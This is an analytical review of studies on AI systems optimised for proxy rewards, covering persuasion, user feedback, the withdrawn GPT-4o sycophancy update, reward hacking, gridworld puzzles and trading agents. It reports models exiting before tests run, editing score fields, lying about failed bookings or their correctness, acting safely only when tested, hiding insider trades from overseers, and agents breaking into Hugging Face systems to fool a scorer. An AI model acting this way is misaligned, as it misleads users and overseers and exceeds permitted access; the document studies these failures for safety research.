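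### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trained on the version that the majority preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience judged only the messages, so an invented detail carried no direct penalty.

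GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Problem | Model | Contests won against the original model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
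| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Some of the changes were small inventions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

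The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute ones. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For elections, it puts Llama's gain of 4.9 percentage points beside increases in disinformation and populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points.

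Success and misleading messages didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products about 57% more often but won only 50.1% of its contests, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of these changes. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. A third model, trained on randomly chosen messages, would have helped to separate the effect of competition from that of fine-tuning.

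El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models again became more persuasive, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. They conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the others depend more on the audience.

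In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to its win rate in the simulation. The gain in persuasiveness therefore seems real, but this doesn't show that people preferred the dishonest descriptions. Real customers can also look things up and punish a seller who lied to them.

The harm rates are less certain than the win rates. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the problems and on 16 of 20 for harmful encouragement. But the check included only about ten clean messages per problem, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. Where GPT-4o flags only 2% of messages, false alarms at that rate would make up about half of the flags.

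### Learning which users to mislead

The simulated customers never asked for false claims, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more direct incentive, in which some users reward harmful replies. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation, rating and training.

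There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved if the chatbot encouraged it. In the second, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. In the third, a user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, a user asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

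The original model had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on harmful actions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

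Few real users would approve of a therapist encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible to such encouragement and had the rest prefer sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

A made-up example shows why the reward favours this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible users give a thumbs-up to sound advice, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement.

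| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 80.2% |

The targeted policy scores highest, though only by 1.4 points. A developer watching average approval would see a small, welcome improvement.

In the experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made the targeting easier. But Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the model wasn't told these users were gullible and the groups differed in some other way.

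A model like this is hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). These benchmarks contain none of the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

Safeguards built from examples or judgements of acceptable behaviour also had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, making it up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful replies but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example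 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was another way to avoid a bad rating, and it was harder to recognise as harmful.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as for the user's own good. They do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

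The main weakness of the study is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues admit that their set-up for advice on harmful actions is unrealistic, and they did not train on real users because of cost and ethical problems. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That assumption seems fair, but these users would probably be less consistent than simulated ones, so the pattern would be weaker and harder to learn in training.

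### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

A feedback signal of this kind contributed to problems with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

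OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 3 points more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points.

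OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on OpenAI's test datasets, but these included no specific test for sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users rate flattery highly, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

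This case matters because it involved real users outside an experiment. However, it is weak evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also did not publish an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice.

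### Cheating an automatic grader

A model can sometimes earn full marks from an automatic grader without solving the problem, as in the earlier coding experiment where an empty test function was enough. It can also make the program exit before any test runs. This may be harmless in itself, but a model rewarded for it might learn something broader.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models in coding environments from the company's own training process. Researchers told the models about possible cheats in advance, either in their instructions or through invented documents added to the training data. The models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

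Outside researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The models solved programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes.

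When the instructions described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues ran six misalignment tests, adapted from Anthropic's, on the models that cheated. The table shows the results for the models trained on documents.

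| Model and run | Average misalignment over six tests | Misalignment on the "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

One test, Frame Colleague, accounts for most of the effect. In the first row, its 65% contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Some of the misalignment also had causes other than cheating. The invented documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when it was trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed, so it is less clear that cheating caused that model's high scores. In another experiment, which combined documents and instructions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

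Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appeared consistently but misalignment did not. This partial replication shows that the effect isn't unique to Anthropic's models, but a developer can't assume that a model that cheats on code will misbehave elsewhere.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adds evidence from another model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its 103 programming problems had deliberately incorrect tests, which gave the model a reason to cheat. A comparison version of the environment had the loopholes closed. Some models were first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that models that then cheated would not start behaving badly in general. The documents did not prevent this emergent misalignment.

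A model trained to exploit some loopholes can start exploiting others without any wider change in its behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After fine-tuning on some kinds, Qwen models exploited the others more often only when asked to cheat, whereas GPT-OSS models did so whether asked or not. GPT-OSS models also showed relatively little emergent misalignment in the UK study. A model's readiness to cheat may therefore be separate from its tendency to do harm, though the two projects used different training methods.

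### Loopholes in the training environment

Models also cheat outside programming tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* summarises experiments, presented at a conference in 2026, that put models in four environments with built-in weaknesses. In one, a summary's score depended on how many words and phrases it shared with a reference text, and capable models wrote summaries that scored well but were less useful. In another, models changed a score field in their submitted file instead of solving the task. In a third, models learned to behave safely when a prompt's style suggested a test and unsafely when it didn't.

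The fourth environment asked models to report whether their own answers were correct, with occasional audits. Suppose claiming to be correct earns 1 point, a false claim that an audit catches costs 3, and admitting an error earns nothing. If the chance of an audit is $q$, a false claim is worth on average

$$(1-q) \times 1 - 3q = 1 - 4q,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below 25%. In IBM's experiment, models claimed to be correct regardless of the truth when audits were infrequent.

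The researchers found that learning one exploit generally helped a model learn others, and that a student model trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more. They consider this broader than ordinary reward hacking because the environment can be flawed even when the reward function is correct. This distinction is hard to apply to the score field, because a reward that a model can change by editing a file doesn't measure whether the model solved the task. IBM's summary gives no rates for these behaviours, so the size of the effects can't be compared with the other results.

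### Safety puzzles in text form

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. Some have two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine of these puzzles into text. They first ran four existing models on them without further training.

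In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always counts the shortcut as a violation. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden one. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can make dry plants look watered, it scored 13 on the observed reward and 3 on the hidden one.

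Çağatan and Zhao interpret these gaps as gaming that emerges without training. For the untrained models, this goes further than the evidence allows. All four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there, but a model exploiting the observed reward would have avoided the shortcut when it carried a penalty. Also, in two of the five puzzles with separate observed and hidden scores, the hidden scores were higher.

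The models may not have known what to do, because the prompts left out the goal and the rewards. In Boat Race, an agent earns points for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9 without instructions and 22 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao infer that an unclear task is not the main explanation, but telling Instruct the goal closed about 54% of the gap between the two models. They also point out that a model can score well by accident. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect.

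The training experiments are stronger evidence. Before training, four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, had very low scores and no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao then trained them on the observed reward alone.

| Puzzle | Model after training | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
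| Absent Supervisor | 14B, before training had fully settled | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |

In Boat Race, the models stepped back and forth over one arrow and never completed the course. This behaviour was easy to find and earned reward immediately, so training reinforced it before the models had tried a full lap. Encouraging exploration, giving the models a longer history and assigning credit to individual steps did not fix the equivalent failure in Absent Supervisor.

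In Boat Race, the model raised the proxy reward without advancing the true objective. In Absent Supervisor, the larger models improved on both the observed score and the designers' true measure, but the observed score improved more, so the gap widened. The 14B model's observed score was near the maximum, which suggests that it may have learned to avoid the penalty when supervised. The untrained models had failed to do this.

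Training on a reward that matched the goal did not always work either. In one such puzzle, about crossing an island, most of the models learned to walk into the water. They lost a point for each step, so ending the game quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. In another such puzzle, which tested whether models could cope with a changed layout, training worked for models of every size. A bad result after reinforcement learning therefore does not always mean that the proxy is bad.

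### Did the models take risks, or only game a test?

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the weakness that the model exploited, usually because a study of cheating needs an opportunity to cheat. The results therefore depend heavily on the setting. For example, if a model finds one of three planted loopholes, we learn little about how many loopholes exist in a company's own training.

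| Evidence | Where the weakness came from | Who could be harmed in real use |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | The audience judged only the messages | Customers, voters and readers |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users rewarded harmful replies or could not see errors | The users themselves |
| OpenAI | Real users sometimes favoured agreement | ChatGPT users |
| Golechha and colleagues | Researchers added three known loopholes | People relying on the code |
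| Çağatan and Zhao | The puzzles' scores differ by design | Nobody directly |

The studies with simulated audiences and users most resemble the problem in advertising, because a false claim about a watch case or a booking can harm the person who believes it. None of the experiments tested for tail risk. They counted bad outputs without estimating how much damage each would cause, so a wrong death toll and an output encouraging someone to take drugs each counted as one failure.

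A program that exits before its tests run is useless. Cheating like this becomes dangerous if someone relies on the program, or if the model does damage while looking for a way to pass. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

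The rates in these studies are poor forecasts for deployed systems. El and Zou used models with 8 billion parameters, and Golechha and colleagues usually chose the version of each model from just after cheating had peaked. A product would also have other safeguards. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on it, though they report no comparable restriction on sales or social media. But a low rate can matter at scale, since three more misleading pitches in every 1,024 would mean about 3,000 more in a million.

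It is also unclear whether the problem grows with capability. IBM's researchers found that exploits became more frequent as models became more capable. But in the UK replication, the larger Olmo model was less misaligned than the smaller one when both had learned from documents, and Çağatan and Zhao found no steady trend across the model sizes they trained. Failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment are probably less likely to be published, which would make the effect look more reliable than it is.

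Most of the detailed evidence on grader hacking concerns programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents another environment for studying how models learn to cheat, notes that it is still unknown whether reward hacking generalises beyond code. The paper also covers only overt cheating on short tasks, not exploits that a model carries out over many steps while hiding its reasoning.

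## Do AI trading agents take on hidden or shared risk?

Trading experiments can measure tail risk more directly than tests of persuasion or coding, because trading losses are measured in money. Trading also has an obvious proxy reward, profit over a test period, which leaves out any disaster that doesn't occur in that period. An AI trading agent could take more risk than its instructions allow, hide the risk it takes, or fail at the same moment as many other agents. Of these three risks, simulations give the most support to joint failure. There is some evidence that agents take too much risk, and very little that they hide it.

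### Return and the Sharpe ratio as rewards

An agent rewarded only for its return has no reason to avoid wild swings. Investors therefore often use the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return above a safe rate by the standard deviation of returns:

$$S = \frac{\bar{R} - R_f}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe asset and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With monthly returns, multiplying by $\sqrt{12}$ gives an annual figure.

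Suppose one agent holds shares that earn 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 3%. Another sells disaster insurance and earns 1% on average in an ordinary month, with a standard deviation of 1%, but each month it has a 2% chance of losing 60%. Assume the risk-free rate is zero.

| | Shares | Disaster insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return in a year without a disaster | 1% | 1% |
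| Annual Sharpe ratio in that year | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| True average monthly return | 1% | −0.2% |
| True annual Sharpe ratio | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The insurance seller has a 78% chance of getting through a one-year test without a disaster. If it does, the two agents score equally on a reward based on returns, but the seller's Sharpe ratio is three times the other agent's. An unskilled fund manager can use the same trade to imitate a skilled one, and the Sharpe ratio makes the trade more attractive by rewarding steady returns.

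The ratio also counts a large gain as risk. Eleven months of 1% returns and a twelfth of 13% give a monthly ratio of 0.6, but if the twelfth month had returned only 2%, the ratio would have been 3.8. An agent can therefore raise its score by selling the right to its largest gains for a small, regular fee.

Results on real prices depend heavily on the test period. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) simulated a simple rule-based program that traded the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum once a week, with and without limits on its positions. The version without limits had a higher return and Sharpe ratio in three of four overlapping two-year periods. The table shows the earliest and latest periods.

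| Period | Position limits | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Yes | −15.9% | −0.45 | 36.6% |
| 2021–2023 | No | −35.1% | −0.93 | 51.0% |
| 2024–2026 | Yes | 2.1% | 0.37 | 19.6% |
| 2024–2026 | No | 39.5% | 1.50 | 15.6% |

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A developer who tested both versions only in 2024–2026 would have removed the limits, and even the maximum drawdown would have seemed to support that choice. Two of the three assets are cryptocurrencies, so the gap would probably be smaller in a more ordinary portfolio.

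### Do agents take more risk than they should?

In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) had existing language models trade Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in a simulation of the first three months of 2024. Large models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4, trading with their full allocation, returned about 30% on average, with a largest fall in value of about 12% along the way. Two smaller models returned less than 4%, with largest falls of less than 2.5%. Nineteen students and staff at Harvard did a similar exercise, and their results were in between.

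Li and colleagues conclude that the large models traded aggressively and with little risk control. However, buying and holding the shares also brought high returns and large falls. When agents committed only part of their money, returns dropped from 29.6% to 12.5% and the largest fall shrank from 12.1% to 5.0%. The return was about 2.5 times the largest fall in both cases, so most of the difference seems to come from how much money the agents invested, not from how well they chose their trades. Adding a "risk manager" agent did not consistently improve returns or reduce losses.

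Li and colleagues compared the agents with people, not with a stated limit on losses, so these results don't show disobedience. Xue came closer to testing limits by having GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divide money among 51 American shares every hour for 40 trading hours. A separate program then cut any position that broke the risk rules, including an 8% cap on each share. GPT-5.5 repeatedly proposed putting a combined 160% of the portfolio into Alphabet's two share classes, whose prices moved almost identically. In one case the program reduced this to 9.5%. The models usually justified each share separately and rarely mentioned that the two would fall together.

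The proposals are clearly poorly diversified, but the number of cuts makes the problem look worse than it is. The program made 2,924 cuts to GPT-5.5's decisions and 1,200 to Gemini's, but it also made 2,040 to a plain buy-and-hold portfolio. After the cuts, both models held less concentrated portfolios than a rule-based program Xue used for comparison.

Xue also tested whether models become more careful when they receive reports of these cuts. With the reports, five models reduced the total size of their proposed positions by an average of 0.48 times the portfolio's value over 52 weekly decisions. Without the reports, they reduced it by 0.44 times the portfolio's value, so most of the reduction would probably have happened anyway.

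Options make excessive risk easier to take, because a small payment can create a large exposure. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price by a certain date. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models trade options in a replay of 2025 prices. In one set of tests, three of the models traded options that expired the same day, with different kinds of information removed. Each model traded on 24 days per test.

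| Information removed | Trades per day | Average largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 4.4% |
| Written task rules | 30.7 | 4.5% |
| The agent's own portfolio state | 16.1 | 12.4% |
| Measures of option risk, and prices over several time scales | 4.4 | 1.0% |

Agents that could not see their own portfolio traded about half as often, but their largest falls in portfolio value nearly tripled. This happened with all three models. Without information about its holdings, an agent can't check whether another purchase would leave it overexposed. Missing information doesn't always increase risk, though. Without the measures of option risk, one model made no trades on 23 of the 24 days.

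Hiding the portfolio also raised the average return by 2.4 percentage points, but the median return fell for all three models. The change in returns was not statistically significant, but a developer selecting agents by average return would have chosen those that couldn't see their holdings.

Removing the written rules made almost no difference to risk. This may be because software rejected any order that broke the margin or position limits, whether or not the agent had read the written rules. The software did not catch every departure from the task. Llama-3.3-70B had instructions to hold shares and buy options that would pay out if the shares fell. For Tesla, it held fewer shares than it should have on 246 of 250 trading days. Without the shares they are meant to insure, such options are a bet that the price will fall.

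### Do agents hide risk?

The option trades give fairly direct evidence, mostly against hidden tail risk. In same-day trading, every model lost money on more than half of the 102 days. Across same-day trading and bets on company earnings, Luo and colleagues counted 38 unusually large gains and only 5 unusually large losses. The agents typically bought options that lost value as time passed, and occasionally profited from a big price move. A seller of disaster insurance would see the opposite pattern, with many small gains and a rare large loss.

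But nobody had trained these models on their trading results. The trades show what existing models choose when asked to trade, and a model trained for months to raise its Sharpe ratio might choose differently. None of the experiments described here trained a language model this way and then examined its positions for rare, large losses.

There is some evidence that a model can conceal wrongdoing. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model was instructed to maximise profit and obey securities law. The model traded illegally on private information it received, then lied to its overseers. It hid its reason for a trade rather than the chance of a loss, but the result suggests that asking an agent to explain its trades is a weak check.

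A learner can also find a harmful strategy that nobody described to it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, but a trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with 20 small purchases, then sell everything at once for more than it cost. The learning agent had to start and finish each round owning nothing, so any lasting profit had to come from moving the price.

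After 500 practice rounds of 21 steps, the agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last, a pattern known as "pump and dump". It made a small but statistically significant profit in 1,000 test rounds at each of the two lower levels of random price movement. The agent's profit matched the roughly 0.0005 a round that the paper's formula gives for the best plan with 20 equal purchases and one sale. At a level of random movement based on Microsoft's shares, the profit was not distinguishable from zero, but the test could have missed a real profit, because detecting a gain of the size measured there would take about 6,000 rounds.

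The result is weaker evidence about profit-seeking than it first appears, because the agent's reward was not its profit. At each step, the reward was

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2,$$

where $S_t$ is the price, $v_t$ is the amount bought and $\kappa$ sets the extra cost of trading quickly. This formula pays the agent for buying, although buying costs money. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead. Either direction is profitable in this market, because a trader can also push the price down in small steps and buy everything back at once. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can arrive at manipulation without any description of it, but not that it found the strategy by seeking profit.

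### When many agents make the same mistake

A bank that uses ten different agents might expect their mistakes to cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why this may fail. They split each agent's trades into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $\sigma_r^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average across $N$ agents is

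$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma_r^2}{N} + \rho\sigma_r^2.$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and combining any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. For eight models, the formula gives 0.011, compared with 0.003 if their remainders had been independent.

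Pairs of models with higher scores on general capability tests had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average capability explained about half of the variation in these correlations, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues infer that buying models from several companies would not solve the problem. But at most three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. The pairs also reuse the same seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than its p-values of 0.001 or lower suggest.

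Some of the remainder may be sensible, because it includes any reaction to price trends, volatility or analysts' opinions. Part of the reason more capable models agree more may be that they read the same information correctly.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 at the two-thirds mark. Language-model agents traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, the price moved steadily closer to the true value as they replaced more of the noise traders. The effect was strongest for models that traded harder against mispricing.

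In another test, every agent received eight comments per round. In one condition, the comments were harmless and mixed. In the other, they all claimed that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure.

| Model | Average price error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction, harmless comments | Orders in the right direction, misleading comments |
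|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Flash Lite | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

The first column shows the error when agents had replaced all the noise traders. Under the misleading comments, each increase in the agents' share made prices less accurate. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. This happened because an agent that takes 27.5% off a true value of 120 will sell until the price falls to 87.

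This is good evidence that agents with the same false information can do more harm together than random traders. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The most capable of the three models traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Ross and colleagues also caused the shared error by giving every agent the same instruction. The market had no informed trader who could profit by buying the asset when it became too cheap, as someone probably would in a real market. The experiments did not test mixtures of different models or vary the number of agents.

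### When everyone tries to leave first

Agents can also cause a crisis without making a mistake. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, each investor either stays in an investment or runs, meaning they sell or withdraw money. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience $\theta$. Staying costs $c$ and pays $b$ if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. If everyone can leave successfully, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below $c/b$.

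In the model, AI may give investors more precise information about the system's strength. This leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour more uniform, so fewer investors run from a sound system and more run from a weak one. AI systems may also rely on the same data. If everyone watches the same signal, the market can either suffer a run or stay stable, because it makes sense for each investor to do what they expect the others to do.

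The last difference is speed. Suppose an AI investor who tries to leave always succeeds, but a human succeeds only with probability $p$. If AI investors make up a share $\mu$ of the market, the threshold becomes

$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\left[(1-\mu)p + \mu\right].$$

The term in brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. With $c/b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.30 when all the investors are human, 0.40 when half are AIs and 0.50 when all are AIs. Systems with resilience between 0.30 and 0.50 would survive among slow human investors but not among fast AI ones.

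This result is theoretical, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate any of its quantities from data. Their model contains only one decision and does not represent time, so it shows that crises become more likely and runs more complete, but not how fast they unfold. They base their claim that a crisis could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks on a separate argument about how quickly AI systems can trade.

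Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse. Ross and colleagues' simulation only partly supports this. Agents with harmless comments kept prices closer to the true value, but volatility still rose as their share of the market grew. If Danielsson and Uthemann are right, a regulator who judged AI trading by calm years would underestimate its risk, just as an investor would by relying on the insurance seller's Sharpe ratio.

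### From simulations to live markets

None of the five experiments risked real money, and most were short. An agent with a 2% chance of disaster each month has a 94% chance of getting through a three-month test without one, and Li and colleagues ran a test of that length. In tests on old prices, a language model may also have learned from its training data which shares went up. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also ran a simulation with current prices from 1 January to 18 February 2026, but a seven-week test is even less likely to include a rare loss.

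Small trading costs can also change the results. Three of Luo and colleagues' eight models had slightly positive average returns in same-day trading, but all three gains disappeared when the researchers raised the trading cost from a hundredth of a cent per contract to a more realistic half a cent.

A replay of past prices cannot show joint failure, because the prices stay the same however many agents sell. A simulated market can show it, but researchers have to decide who else trades and how strongly prices respond. Such simulations are useful for finding ways a market could fail, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often it will.

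Simpler algorithms have already failed together in live markets. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs that followed similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion in market value. Those programs were not language models, and most had narrow tasks within one market. The crash shows that automated traders can amplify a fall, but not whether newer agents are more or less likely to do so.

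Official bodies are examining the question, and Danielsson and Uthemann cite recent reports on AI from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. They point out that automatic trading halts have worked well against high-speed algorithms, but doubt that halts will work as well against AI agents, which could learn to anticipate them and move their trades to other markets. They offer no data on this.

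## Which remedies reduce the damage, and what do they cost?

A trading halt acts only once prices have started to fall. Designers and regulators can also act earlier by changing the reward, limiting how far the optimiser moves, making those who profit bear more of the losses, or measuring something closer to the true objective. Many of these remedies have reduced the damage in tests. They differ in how well they handle dangers absent from past data, and some give up much of the benefit of optimising.

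### Charging for rare losses

An average can hide a rare disaster among many small gains. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst results. If $n$ equally likely outcomes run from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, the CVaR for the worst share $\alpha$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} x_i.$$

Take two imaginary trading policies with ten equally likely outcomes each.

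| | Steady policy | Insurance seller |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Five of 1, five of 2 | Nine of 4, one of −20 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Second-worst outcome | 1 | 4 |
| CVaR for the worst 20% | 1 | −8 |

A reward based on the average favours the insurance seller, and one based on CVaR favours the steady policy. Designers can also blend the two. Here a weight of just over 1% on CVaR is enough to switch the choice to the steady policy, which lowers the average return by only 0.1.

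Many training methods limit the average cost of a policy's actions instead. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out that such a limit cannot guarantee how often the total cost will exceed a threshold. They limit a quantile of the cost, which controls how often that happens, though in practice their method can be too cautious and reduce return. A quantile also does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. If the insurance seller's disaster cost 200 instead of 20, its second-worst outcome would still be 4, but its CVaR would fall to −98.

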